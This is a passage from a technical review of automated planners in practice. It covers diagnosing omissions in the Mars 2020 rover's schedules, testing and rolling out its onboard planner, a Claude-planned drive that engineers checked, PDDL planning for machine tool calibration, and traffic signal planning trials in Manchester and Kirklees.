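| Mast free (activity 6 uses it from 12:00 to 15:00) | 09:00–12:00 and 15:00–18:00 |

Crosscheck first examines each constraint separately and finds that each permits some time. It then checks the pairs. The window and drilling constraints both allow 12:00 to 13:00, the window and mast constraints 10:00 to 12:00, and the drilling and mast constraints 15:00 to 18:00. No time satisfies all three constraints, so Crosscheck reports all three as the cause. A planner could fix this by extending the window to 15:30, moving activity 6 half an hour later, or having the drilling finish by 11:30.

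Crosscheck cannot determine which change is sensible. If the scientists chose the window because of the sunlight, extending it to 15:30 would make the schedule valid but result in a poor photograph. JPL limits the choice somewhat by using an activity dictionary to specify which equipment an activity uses and which states it requires. But science planners set time windows and dependencies themselves, so a planner might still remove a dependency that somebody had added for a good reason.

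In the worst case, this search has to try every combination of the *n* kinds of constraint, and the work grows in proportion to *n* × 2ⁿ. Agrawal and colleagues list only seven kinds, and Crosscheck merges all constraints of the same kind before it begins, so there are at most 127 combinations. The largest conflict they had seen in realistic plans involved three constraints, and only 63 combinations are that size or smaller. They mention a known, more efficient algorithm but say that this calculation was not what slowed Crosscheck down. Merging makes the answer less specific, since "state requirements" may cover several states. Crosscheck therefore also looks for the states and equipment that the missing activity shares with the activity placed just before the failure.

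The search stops at the smallest size at which it finds a conflict, so it may reveal problems one at a time. If the scientists' window had closed at 11:30, Crosscheck would have reported only the conflict between the window and the drilling. A planner who extended the window to 13:00 would then have found the conflict over the mast.

An activity can also pass this stage and fail when the scheduler adds its heating and waking time. The scheduler then records which limit ruled out each start time it tried, and Crosscheck lists the different reasons. An energy shortage rarely has a single cause, so a planner can click on a time to see everything that used energy before it, with the largest users first. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the top two are preheating for the drive system (about 232 watt-hours) and for the arm (about 162 watt-hours). A planner who looked only at the requested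 activities could easily have missed them.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this list could mislead. It goes back to the start of the plan even if the battery has been full since then, and energy used before the battery was full doesn't affect how much is left afterwards. They planned to remove the entries from before that point.

### Feedback from the people who used it

The developers held weekly sessions with science planners, who created plans, ran Copilot and used Crosscheck to diagnose the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases the planners could see what to change from the short notes attached to a missing activity. Some terms, including "valid intervals", were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background. To understand the whole display, users also had to know that Copilot places activities in order of priority. The developers expected new users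 to need further training.

This evidence is encouraging but informal. It comes from the people who built the tool, and it includes no count of correct and incorrect diagnoses and no controlled comparison with planners working without the tool. The sessions also tested whether users could get an activity into the schedule, which is easier to observe than whether they had relaxed the right constraint.

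Crosscheck was part of the ground system that supported the rover's daily operations in March 2021, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides by engineers who worked on the rover's operations, still lists it among the feedback tools.

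The same slides show a weakness in explanations that come from a ground model. The mission used three unreconciled models of the rover's power, and the one on the ground was too cautious. Operators worked around this by marking some activities as optional, so that the ground model would not count their energy. The rover often carried out these activities even when the ground model would have found too little energy for them. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols (Martian days) in which 96% of optional activities succeeded, though some of those would have passed the ground check anyway. Copilot could therefore correctly report that it left out an activity because its model showed too little energy, even though the rover would have had enough.

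### A schedule that changes sixteen times a day

On earlier rovers, and on Perseverance until October 2023, activities ran at fixed times that operators had chosen on Earth. Operators could not predict exactly how long a drive or a preheat would take, so they added generous margins. Curiosity's activities took on average 28% less time than predicted, and the rover then often stayed awake with nothing to do. An onboard planner can start the next activity early or put the rover to sleep.

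*In OBP We Trust*, a 2024 paper by Parjan and Gaines on testing the onboard planner, describes its two parts. The scheduler builds schedules by the same method as Copilot, and the plan controller starts the activities. The controller can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay it if, for example, a motor is too cold. If the delay is too long, the controller cancels the activity and the scheduler looks for another time. The scheduler also builds a new schedule after any large departure from the current one. Reich and Chien report that it ran between 5 and 55 times per sol in flight, averaging about 16. Operators on Earth cannot review these schedules before the rover acts on them, so an explanation can help them only before execution, using a predicted schedule, or afterwards.

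The team originally meant to simulate many of the ways a sol might turn out. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, operators now simulate the most likely case and deal with real problems as they arise. Time windows, dependencies and heating rules leave few ways for a sol to unfold, and the rover's fault protection is a further safeguard.

Dependencies also keep one omission from causing others. In a test that Parjan and Gaines describe, activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. D could run if C had either finished or been dropped from the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. When the test engineer made A fail, the planner dropped C but still ran D and E in the right order. The team that drives the rover planned to structure its activities this way.

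In flight, the planner sometimes leaves out an activity for reasons an operator might not guess. If an activity depends on another that does not exist, the planner treats the dependency as unmet, even when it only requires that the other activity is *not* scheduled. This rule is cautious because a mistaken reference blocks an activity instead of allowing it, but it looks illogical to someone who doesn't know the reason. The planner also accepts up to 100 activities but considers only some of them at a time. In a test with 20 activities and a limit of ten, the first schedule contained only the ten with the highest priority. The other ten were missing because the planner had not yet considered them, not because of a conflict.

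### Testing the onboard planner

The engineers did most of the software testing for the first release in spring 2022. They could not try every combination of durations, temperatures, battery levels and failures, so they mainly tested one capability at a time. Unlike a team preparing for a landing, they also had a record of hundreds of sols on Mars. They converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into plans for the new software and used the measured temperatures and durations in simulations. With these data available, they dropped a planned series of formal tests under randomly varied conditions. Most tests ran in a simulation of the rover's software. A few needed a testbed with real flight computers, and the final rehearsals used a nearly identical rover on Earth.

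The two published accounts of the campaign give different totals:

| | Parjan and Gaines (2024) | Reich and Chien (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of related tests | 32 | 35 |
| Individual test cases | – | 182 |
| Requirements met | 154 | 139, including software guidance items |
| Problems found in testing | 57, all resolved | 59 reports opened |
| Anomalies found in flight | – | 6 |

The paper covers only the first release. The slides are later but give a lower number of requirements, so the two counts must be based on different methods, which neither source describes. Their figures for the number of problems are closer.

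Several of the critical problems involved heating. The planner had to read temperatures, look up how long to heat, and allow for heating that continued while the rover slept. For each problem, the team either changed the software and repeated the test or gave operators a rule for avoiding it. These tests were directly relevant to safety because moving a cold motor can damage it. The kind of omission that Crosscheck explains usually means that the mission loses an observation.

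Engineers also needed a way to investigate the planner's decisions on Mars. Sending home a full record of every scheduling run would use too much of the rover's limited radio capacity, so the rover sends a summary with the final schedule and the conditions before and after. A program called test_gen then reruns the onboard scheduling code on Earth from the same starting conditions and produces a complete trace of its steps, including its estimates of energy and power. The method relies on engineers having the same inputs the rover used and on the code always making the same choices from them. On Deep Space 1, a difference in a single file between the spacecraft and the ground made the two searches diverge.

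Like Crosscheck, test_gen can show that the planner dropped an activity because the battery estimate was too low, but an engineer would have to compare the estimate with other measurements to discover that it was wrong.

### Rollout and record

JPL introduced the planner gradually. Chien describes weekly walkthroughs with scientists from February to May 2023, three short trials on Perseverance between May and July, and a full rehearsal on the Earth-based rover in August. More than 150 staff had completed a seven-session course before the change in October. The first release mainly saved energy for later sols. A second release allowed operators to add optional activities and to let the planner reorder others.

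The team also agreed beforehand on when it would return to fixed schedules. The conditions Hazelrig and colleagues list include planning shifts that remained too long, a build-up of manual workarounds, and gaps in the simulation that checked commands. The team was especially strict about heating, which had caused the most trouble in the tests. Even a slight thermal anomaly would probably have sent the mission back to fixed schedules.

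The rover has not had to return to fixed schedules for normal planning. It used them from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars, and it also uses them in safe mode and during software updates. By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 scheduling runs and 11,864 user-requested activities. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the abstract of a later talk with the same title, gives totals to December 2025 of more than 400 plans, 700 sols and 12,000 activities, and over 20 kilometres of driving.

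More recently, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly, and a 2026 article in the magazine Aerospace America reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. Two years without a forced return to fixed schedules is good evidence that the system as a whole works, but that system includes the fault protection, ground simulation and operators as well as the planner.

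### Where the operators' trust came from

Testing provided the main evidence that the planner deserved trust. It exposed more than fifty problems before the planner took control, including heating faults that no explanation of a missing photograph would have revealed. Operators also had to become comfortable with a planner that rearranged their work after they had sent it, which testing could not achieve. Hazelrig and colleagues write that this comfort came from giving operations leaders time to see for themselves how the planner behaved. The gradual rollout gave people that experience while they could still return to the earlier way of working. Hazelrig and colleagues also think that operators tolerated the planner's failures, which were harder to understand than ordinary command errors, because the benefits were large.

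It is harder to tell how much the explanations contributed. Science planners had used Copilot and Crosscheck for more than two and a half years before the onboard planner took over, so they had already seen the same algorithm leave activities out and had practised changing constraints in response. This probably made the onboard version more familiar to them. However, the same team also went through the training and the trials, and JPL had no comparison group that worked without explanations.

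Besides explaining confusing behaviour, the team used ground software to reduce it. Experienced operators expected the planner to save heat and waking time, and were surprised at how "dumb" it was. About nine times out of ten, it simply started an activity as early as its window allowed. JPL trained them to expect this and built a ground tool that adjusts the windows to save energy. In another case, a preheat could take longer than predicted and push an activity past its latest start time, so the rover dropped it. Operators could prevent this by hand, but teaching everyone the details would have been "a nightmare", according to the slides. Chien explains that if a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the ground software now adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. The helper wakes the rover and begins the heating in time. This uses some energy, but the omission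 now seldom happens, so operators no longer need to diagnose it.

Operators could not see an explanation for other surprises. The heating software's workarounds for hardware limits reduced the margins but did not appear in any display. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the rover sometimes seemed to disobey the laws of physics.

### Drives planned with a generative model

The onboard planner schedules Perseverance's drives, but people on Earth normally choose the route and mark it with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover instead followed waypoints from a generative AI model and drove 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model, Anthropic's Claude, analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced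 a continuous path.

Claude also wrote the drive commands in the language JPL uses for its rovers. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. This self-criticism may have improved the route, but neither Anthropic nor JPL offers it as evidence that the route was safe.

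The engineers also checked the result by running the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verifying more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions along the route. The number of variables does not show how accurately the simulation represented the sand and rocks. The engineers reviewed the route themselves as well and made small changes. Images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

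Perseverance had a further safeguard during the drives. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover's standard autonomous mode detects obstacles with stereo cameras, steers around them, and avoids zones that human planners have marked as forbidden. JPL's reconstruction of the drive on 10 December shows the navigation software comparing possible paths as the rover moved.

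When Copilot leaves out an activity, an engineer can trace the omission to a step and a set of written constraints, and can rerun the code to confirm it. Claude can give reasons for a route, but engineers have no written domain model to check whether those reasons determined its choice. JPL therefore judged the route by its predicted consequences and by images that Claude had not used. These checks did not require knowing why Claude chose a particular waypoint. They were practical because a route of a few hundred metres is short enough for people to inspect before the rover sets off.

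## Machine tool calibration: planning measurements under limits of time and uncertainty

A plan for calibrating a machine tool, like the route of a short rover drive, is short enough for people to inspect before anyone carries it out. A machine tool cuts parts to shape by moving a cutter around a workpiece, or the workpiece around the cutter. It never moves exactly as commanded, so its owner periodically takes it out of production to measure its errors. Simon Parkinson and colleagues at the University of Huddersfield used planners to choose the instruments and the order of the measurements, and compared the resulting plans with those of human experts.

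### Twenty-one errors

A simple machine tool has three straight axes, X, Y and Z, at right angles to one another. Movement along each axis is subject to six errors. The moving part can stop in the wrong place (positioning error), stray from the line in two directions (two straightness errors) or tilt about three directions (pitch, yaw and roll). The three axes therefore have 18 errors between them, and each of the three pairs of axes can also depart from a right angle, which adds three squareness errors.

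Parkinson (2014), in *Construction of Machine Tool Calibration Plans Using Domain-Independent Automated Planning*, puts the cost of downtime at up to £120 an hour. If a machine has 21 errors, and an engineer can measure each by two methods, with two instruments for each method, there are 84 possible measurements. Parkinson gives the number of plans as 84!, or about 3 × 10¹²⁶. That is too high, because a plan needs only one measurement per error. Choosing one of four options for each error and ordering the 21 measurements still allows 4²¹ × 21!, or about 2 × 10³², plans.

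The order of measurements affects downtime because instruments take time to set up. Once an engineer has aligned a laser interferometer, which measures movement with a beam of light, changing its optics to measure another error on the same axis is quicker than setting it up again. Some instruments can also work at the same time. *Automatic planning for machine tool calibration* (Parkinson, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012) explains that both tests must then use the same speed, stopping points and pauses, and that neither instrument may block or heat the other.

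The order of measurements affects accuracy because some results depend on others. To measure squareness, an engineer can place a granite square on the machine and run a displacement gauge along its edge. The readings include the straightness errors of the two axes, so the engineer subtracts these using separate measurements. If the machine has warmed up between measurements, the straightness errors have changed and the correction is wrong. *Automated planning to minimise uncertainty of machine tool calibration* (Parkinson, Longstaff and Fletcher, 2014) describes a milling machine on which one straightness error quadrupled when the temperature rose by 4.5 °C.

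### Half an hour apart or four hours apart

Measurement uncertainty is the range around a result within which the true value probably lies. Engineers combine independent sources of uncertainty *uᵢ* and then multiply by a coverage factor *k*:

*u* = √(Σ *uᵢ*²),  *U* = *k* × *u*

With *k* = 2, the true value lies within ±*U* of the result with about 95% confidence.

Suppose an engineer measures the straightness of the X axis at 09:00. The workshop is warming by 0.5 °C an hour, and the straightness error grows by 2 µm (thousandths of a millimetre) per degree. All other sources of uncertainty in the squareness measurement combine to 3 µm. For simplicity, the whole unmeasured drift counts as one more source:

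| Squareness measured at | Temperature rise | Drift in straightness | *u* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | 0.25 °C | 0.5 µm | √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.0 µm | 6.1 µm |
| 13:00 | 2 °C | 4 µm | √(3² + 4²) = 5 µm | 10 µm |

If the tolerance is ±20 µm, a reading of 12 µm at 09:30 shows that the machine conforms, because the true error is probably below 18.1 µm. The same reading at 13:00 does not show whether the machine conforms, because the true error could be 22 µm.

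A planner that minimises time may still choose 13:00. The laser measures straightness and the square measures squareness, so the quickest plan may finish the laser work before the engineer starts using the square. Squareness depends on the straightness of two axes, and the engineer has to realign the laser for each. With only one axis, the planner could leave straightness until the end of the laser work without adding time. A planner that minimises uncertainty would schedule the two straightness measurements and the squareness measurement together, then have the engineer set up the laser again for the remaining tests.

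Parkinson ran the planner on a three-axis test problem with three different metrics:

| Planner minimised | Estimated duration (h:min) | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 33:12 | 99 µm |
| Uncertainty | 34:12 | 52 µm |
| Average of the two | 33:38 | 53 µm |

The fastest plan placed an angular measurement between the straightness and squareness tests, so they were about an hour further apart and the temperature rose between them. The plan with the lowest uncertainty ran two straightness tests and then the squareness test, during which the temperature varied by only 0.3 °C. It also had the engineer remove instruments and set them up again when adjusting them would have been enough, because wasted time was not penalised. The compromise plan cut 34 minutes from the extra hour this plan took compared with the fastest, and its uncertainty was only 1 µm higher.

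### From calibration to a planning model

Parkinson's first model was a hierarchical task network, which gives the planner recipes for breaking a large task into smaller ones. It could not handle simultaneous measurements. The group then wrote a PDDL model, which Parkinson, Longstaff and colleagues, in *The Application of Automated Planning to Machine Tool Calibration*, presented to planning researchers. In the thesis version, the model has five actions:

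- **Set up** places an instrument on an axis to measure a particular error.
- **Adjust position** moves it along the axis, for example when a straight edge 0.8 m long has to cover 1.2 m of travel.
- **Adjust error** prepares the same instrument for a different error.
- **Measure** takes the readings.
- **Remove** takes the instrument off the axis.

The problem instance specifies how long each action takes with each instrument. An engineer can set up an instrument only if it can measure the error, nothing blocks it on the axis being measured, and the factory is open. Any instruments already in use must be on the same axis and compatible with the new one.

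To minimise uncertainty, Parkinson divided the "measure" action into two, one for errors that depend on other measurements and one for errors that do not. Before straightness is measured, the model uses the largest straightness error the tolerance permits. Afterwards, it uses a smaller value plus an allowance for temperature change. The planner can therefore lower the plan's uncertainty score by scheduling the straightness measurement shortly before the squareness measurement.

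When the owner allows only one day, the planner can also use the model to select which errors to measure, maximising their total importance. On six five-axis problems with 41 errors each, it selected between 10 and 17. The importance of an error depends on the machine. For instance, roll of the vertical axis matters little on a three-axis machine because it only turns a cutter that is already spinning.

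### What PDDL could not express

The uncertainty formula needs a square root, but PDDL has only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Parkinson and Longstaff (2012), in *Increasing the Numeric Expressiveness of the Planning Domain Definition Language*, tried the Babylonian method, which finds the root of a number *S* by repeatedly improving a guess:

*xₙ₊₁* = ½ (*xₙ* + *S*/*xₙ*)

For *S* = 10 and a first guess of 10, this gives 5.5, 3.659, 3.196 and 3.162, the last of which is correct to three decimal places. They made each step a planner action. Finding the root of 1,000 needed only 11 steps, but their encoding forced the planner to take 1,000 steps.

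Parkinson later wrote a program that combined a fixed number of steps into one long formula before planning began. This was faster, but someone had to choose the first guess without knowing which number's square root the planner would need. Starting from 5, two steps give the square root of 5,000 as 256, when it is about 71. Such an error could lead a planner to accept a plan that misses its goal, and a validator using the same formula would accept it too. Parkinson kept the relative error in the experiments to 0.0001 or less.

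These formulas also covered only one kind of laser measurement. Adding formulas for every method would have made the model too hard to solve, so Parkinson kept only the sources of uncertainty that depend on the order of the plan. The resulting score is useful for comparing plans, but engineers would need a further calculation to get the actual measurement uncertainty.

Parkinson also had to simplify how the model represents temperature. PDDL+ can describe a smoothly changing temperature, but the planners that supported it either could solve only small problems or were not publicly available. Parkinson therefore divided a 48-hour temperature record into periods with a constant rate of change. In one 42-minute period, the temperature rises by 0.00595 °C a minute, a quarter of a degree in total. The model assumes that the workshop repeats the same temperature cycle, and it can miss a brief change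 during a long measurement, such as the effect of a factory door that opens at ten every morning. Parkinson also had to exclude simultaneous measurements, because nobody had worked out their effect on uncertainty.

Even after these changes, Parkinson found only one planner, LPG-td, that could solve the problems, so there was no second planner to check it against. LPG-td keeps improving its plan until it reaches a time limit, ten minutes in these tests, and does not guarantee the best plan. On another three-axis problem, it returned a plan of 29:42 with a score of 76 µm when set to minimise time. When set to minimise uncertainty, it returned a plan that was both shorter, at 28:03, and had a lower score, 52 µm. Unless the thesis contains a misprint, the planner had failed to find a shorter plan that its model allowed. Parkinson checked every plan in this experiment with a validator called VAL,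 but validators do not look for shorter plans.

### The savings and who judged them

The main industrial case was a five-axis gantry machine, with three straight and two rotary axes, 41 geometric errors and some additional tests of the spindle. An engineer from a calibration company and an academic specialist each wrote a plan, and both plans proved feasible when carried out. Parkinson compared their durations with estimates for the planners' output, using first the slowest timings from the two experts and then best-case timings:

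| Source of plan | Slowest timings | Best-case timings |
|---|---|---|
| Task-network model | 12:45 | 12:10 |
| PDDL model | 11:52 | 11:18 |

The industrial expert's plan took 12:30 and the academic's 13:30. Parkinson and colleagues report a saving of 10.6%, worth £134 per calibration. At 11:18, the PDDL plan is 72 minutes shorter than the industrial expert's, a saving of 9.6%; the 10.6% comes from dividing by the PDDL plan's time instead of the expert's. With the slowest timings, the saving is 38 minutes, or 5%. Some of the 72 minutes may come from the optimistic timings rather than better planning. The saving is still plausible because the PDDL plan scheduled the positioning and roll measurements together, which neither expert's plan did.

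The evidence on uncertainty is weaker. The group reports a 58% reduction for a three-axis machine, but the baseline is a plan that the planner produced when set to maximize uncertainty. Parkinson's thesis gives the two scores as 28 and 47 µm in one place and 20 and 48 µm in another, so the reduction is either 40% or 58%. Either reduction shows that the order of measurements matters, but not that the planner does better than an engineer who already knows to keep related measurements together.

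Calibration experts provided the knowledge in the model, the timings and the plans for comparison, and also evaluated the planner's output. Parkinson goes through the plans step by step and concludes that they are valid and sensibly ordered, but reports no ratings or panel of independent judges. He acknowledges that experts with other opinions or newer methods might produce better plans.

### Three ways to write a model

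In 2013 some of the same researchers asked how best to write such models. *Knowledge Engineering Tools in Planning*, by Shah, Chrpa and colleagues, compares writing PDDL in a text editor with using two specialised tools. It draws on machine tool calibration, road accident management and urban traffic control. In itSIMPLE, the modeller draws diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design, and the tool translates them into PDDL. In GIPO, the modeller specifies which states each object can be in before defining any actions.

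| | Text editor | itSIMPLE | GIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Similar to itSIMPLE | Similar to text editor | Usually much more |
| How most errors come to light | Test plans look wrong | A planner fails on a test problem | Automatic checks before any planning |
| Length of model | Shortest | About 10% longer | About twice as long |
| Ease of later changes | Hard for anyone but the author | Easiest, because the diagrams serve as documentation | Hard for non-experts |

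Hand-written models were the most prone to errors, often because the modeller had left out a constraint. The modeller would run a planner on small problems, notice something wrong in a plan, add a constraint and try again. The finished models tended to have too many constraints, which can slow a planner down or rule out good plans. On Deep Space 1, analysts took several times longer to diagnose missing plans than incorrect ones, so adding constraints too freely may introduce faults that are harder to diagnose than those it fixes.

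GIPO's checks find contradictions within a model, such as an action that refers to an undefined state, but they cannot compare the model with a real machine. Listing the permitted states might still help, because someone modelling the earlier rover would have to decide whether "driving with the arm out" belonged on the list. However, GIPO was a poor fit for calibration because its language could not represent actions with durations.

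Shah and colleagues based these findings on their own experience. They did not count errors or have several people model the same application under controlled conditions. They also found the interacting equations in the calibration model hard to debug, and could check them only by running VAL on a finished plan.

### Is calibration safety-critical?

A bad calibration plan mainly costs money. The machine stands idle longer than necessary, or the owner scraps good parts and repairs a machine that was within tolerance. People are in danger only if the machine makes a part that is out of tolerance, inspectors fail to notice, and the part is used where its dimensions affect safety, such as in an aircraft.

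Unrecognised uncertainty is more dangerous than large uncertainty. In the earlier example, an engineer who takes the squareness reading at 13:00 and correctly reports ±10 µm will not pass a machine that reads 12 µm. An engineer who forgets about the drift and reports ±6.1 µm will pass it, although its true error could be 22 µm. A planner that keeps the two measurements close together reduces the harm from this mistake, but engineers still need to calculate the uncertainty from the temperatures on the day, which may differ from those in the model.

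### Experts reading the plans

None of the published calibration systems explained its plans. They returned lists of actions with start times and durations, which the researchers drew as charts. Parkinson inferred the reasons for the order of the tests by reading the plans. For example, roll came last among the tests on an axis because it needed a different instrument, and the three squareness tests were grouped because they used the same one. These reasons are plausible, especially from the person who wrote the model, but Parkinson did not test them by forbidding a choice and planning again. The runs with different metrics came closer to an explanation because they showed how much longer a more accurate order would take.

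Such a comparison can leave out a benefit of the industrial expert's plan. This expert first measured the errors that affect other errors, so that an engineer who found a fault could correct it before it influenced later results. The academic took all the measurements before recommending any correction, and the planner's order was closer to the academic's. The planning model has no action for correcting a fault, so it cannot represent the benefit of finding one early. As with the rover's missing arm rule, the expert would have had to notice this omission, because software could only have reported that the expert's order takes longer.

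Acting on that discovery would also have been hard. Engineers often find unexpected constraints on site, such as too little space for the laser, and someone then has to change the problem instance or the model and plan again. Parkinson writes that working directly with the PDDL files is difficult and that industrial use would require a suitable editing tool, which did not yet exist. Without one, a calibration engineer who finds a fault in the model needs a planning specialist to fix it.

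## Urban traffic control: checking a planner that sets traffic signals

Traffic on a busy road changes within minutes, whereas a machine awaiting calibration hardly changes between the engineer reading the plan and placing the first instrument. A planner that sets traffic signals therefore needs a new problem instance each time it runs, and software has to assemble most of it from traffic data. Researchers at the University of Huddersfield, who included traffic control in their 2013 comparison of modelling methods, have built such planners with several British transport authorities.

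Many cities already control their signals automatically. SCOOT, a widely used system, counts vehicles with wire loops in the road surface and adjusts the timings slightly from one signal cycle to the next. SCOOT handles ordinary variation well but responds slowly to a road closure or a concert. *A CASP Based Solution for Traffic Signal Optimisation* (2025) points out that systems reacting to sensors cannot use knowledge of traffic that has not yet reached their area. Engineers can write special timings by hand, but this may take days or weeks.

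### Roads as queues

*Embedding Automated Planning within Urban Traffic Management Operations* (McCluskey and Vallati, 2017) describes the PDDL+ model behind much of this work. The model treats each one-way stretch of road between two junctions as a queue, with a current number of vehicles and a maximum. Each junction runs through a fixed sequence of stages, which are sets of movements that have a green light at the same time. Between two stages there is an intergreen, a short interval in which vehicles clear the junction and pedestrians can cross.

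The planner's only action is to end the current stage at a junction. It can do this only if it controls the junction and the stage has lasted its minimum time. Everything else happens through processes, which change a number continuously while their conditions hold, and events, which occur as soon as their conditions hold. One process times the stage. Another moves vehicles from one road to the next at a given rate during green, and stops if the first road is empty or the second is full. An event ends any stage that reaches its maximum time. The goal is a limit on the number of vehicles on particular roads.

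### One junction in numbers

*On-the-Fly Knowledge Acquisition for Automated Planning Applications* (Bhatnagar, Mund and colleagues, 2022) includes part of a problem instance for a single junction. Road 1 holds 45 vehicles and has room for 54. Its light has been green for 4 seconds, and the stage must last between 10 and 120 seconds. During green, vehicles move from road 1 to road X at a turn rate of 0.3 per second. The goal is to have fewer than 20 vehicles on road 1.

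Suppose also that 0.1 vehicles a second arrive on road 1, that the junction has one other stage with a ten-second minimum, and that each intergreen lasts 5 seconds. The number of vehicles on road 1 then falls by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a second on green and rises by 0.1 a second on red:

| Time | What happens | Vehicles on road 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Light already green | 45 |
| 116 s | Stage reaches its maximum and ends | 21.8 |
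| 136 s | Light turns green again | 23.8 |
| 156 s | Goal reached | 19.8 |

The planner ends the other stage as soon as its minimum time has passed, which keeps road 1 on red for only 20 seconds. If the other stage ran for a minute, road 1 would take about 230 seconds to reach the goal.

Road X also receives 0.2 vehicles a second from road 2, so it gains 0.5 a second if the next junction lets nothing out. With 30 free spaces, it would fill in a minute. Road 1 would still hold 33 vehicles, which would stop despite the green light. The planner therefore has to time neighbouring junctions together, and the reason for a change at one junction may be several streets away.

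### The Manchester trial

McCluskey and Vallati tested the planner on part of Salford, in Greater Manchester, with 34 road links and 15 junctions. The planner controlled seven of the junctions. Transport for Greater Manchester chose the area and supplied the traffic data, which BT's systems combined. KAM Futures managed the project, and Infohub, a small company, independently validated the results.

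The partners wanted strategies for abnormal events such as road closures, roadworks and surges in demand. When operators spotted a problem, the planner's strategy would replace the fixed signal timings until it reached the goal. The trial took place entirely in simulation, using historical data from the morning rush hour. The planner needed less than 30 seconds to produce plans of about 30 to several hundred stage changes. In its own simulation, they cleared the congestion faster than the fixed timings did:

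| Test | Fixed timings | Planner | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road holding 300 vehicles | 430 s | 370 s | 14% |
| Three roads, with 600 extra vehicles arriving | 2,845 s | 1,500 s | 47% |
| Every road in the area full | 1,985 s | 1,400 s | 29% |
| One road, with roadworks nearby | 815 s | 630 s | 23% |

The comparison favours the planner because engineers had optimised the fixed timings for a normal rush hour. McCluskey and Vallati acknowledge this but point out that those timings would have been in use when the event began. Antoniou, Batsakis and colleagues argue in *Enabling the Use of a Planning Agent for Urban Traffic Management*, a longer account of the project, that SCOOT would have done little better than the fixed timings because it adapts gradually. They did not test this by running SCOOT.

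The partners checked the plans in two ways. First, a group that included transport operators read the plan for the one-road test. They knew roughly what a sensible plan would do: give long greens to the stages that emptied the road, short greens to the others, and enough green at the next junctions to keep the traffic moving. The planner's strategy was close to this. For the other three tests, it was much harder to work out a common-sense plan, and the group could see only a sensible pattern of green lights at the right junctions. This check was therefore weakest in the tests where the planner saved the most time.

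Second, the partners ran the strategies in two simulators that follow individual vehicles. The transport authority used AIMSUN, and Infohub used SUMO. McCluskey and Vallati reasoned that plans from an accurate domain model would also reach their goals in these simulators, so a failure would reveal a fault in the model. In the one-road test, the road took slightly longer to clear in both simulators than the planner had predicted, but the saving was larger, at about 20%. This is good evidence for the model because the simulators did not share its simplifications. However, the 47% saving for three roads comes from the planner's own simulation.

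The project also exposed faults in the data and the model. The flow figures in an existing traffic database were averages for that time of day, but the researchers had treated them as the maximum rates at which a queue could move. The averages are lower than the maximum when the road is not saturated. The model also assumed that a vehicle entering a road immediately joined the queue at the far end, and it left out some roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. These simplifications may explain why the planner's predictions were slightly optimistic.

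The one-road test was also unrealistic because it started with 300 vehicles, far more than the road could hold. The realistic way to create the congestion was to increase the flow of traffic into the road, but the planner then failed to find a plan. It returned a valid plan for the impossible starting state without a warning.

### Building the starting state in Kirklees

Later work covered a 1.3-kilometre corridor with six junctions in Kirklees, West Yorkshire, on a route between Huddersfield's ring road and the M1 motorway. Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted software to build the problem instance whenever something unusual happened. They divided the data into three groups:

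- **Fixed facts**, such as the road layout, the capacity of each road, the stages and their time limits. The software extracts most of these from ASTRID, a database of SCOOT's past readings. The researchers added missing roads by studying maps, and checked the result by hand.
- **Turn rates**, which the software estimates from records for a similar time of year, day of the week and time of day.
- **Current conditions**, meaning the number of vehicles on each road and the state of each signal. These come directly from SCOOT, because ASTRID takes several minutes to process new readings.

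People still have to specify the goal and describe the effect of an accident, for example by setting a turn rate to zero where a movement is blocked.

Assembling the instance takes less than a second, but planning can take a minute or more. By then the traffic has changed, so the software first simulates the next minute and gives the planner the predicted state. Plans cover at most 15 minutes because the simulation stays accurate for only 15 to 30 minutes.

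In Manchester, the model had been tested with two independent simulators. Nobody had built such a simulation of the Kirklees corridor, so the researchers used the PDDL+ model to simulate the traffic as well as to plan. They checked the model by simulating signal timings that SCOOT had used and comparing the predicted traffic with the sensor records. This tested the model against real traffic, but mostly in conditions that SCOOT was handling. It is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy during accidents and large events, which the planner is mainly meant to handle.

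### A valid plan for the wrong traffic

Bhatnagar and colleagues describe several ways false information can enter the problem instance. Sensors can fail, and one that covers several lanes may count two vehicles crossing together as one. Because SCOOT updates its readings as the signals change, some are older than others when planning begins. The format of one type of SCOOT report also did not indicate whether the report described the stage that had just ended or the one about to start.

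The junction described earlier shows what such errors can do. In each row below, road 1 really holds 45 vehicles at the start and the goal is still fewer than 20:

| Error | Planner's prediction | What really happens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn rate is 0.2 vehicles a second, not 0.3 | 19.8 vehicles after 156 s | 33.4 vehicles after 156 s |
| Sensor reports 30 vehicles | 19.8 vehicles after 51 s | 34.8 vehicles after 51 s |
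| Sensor reports 15 vehicles | Goal already met, so no action needed | The usual timings continue and the congestion remains |

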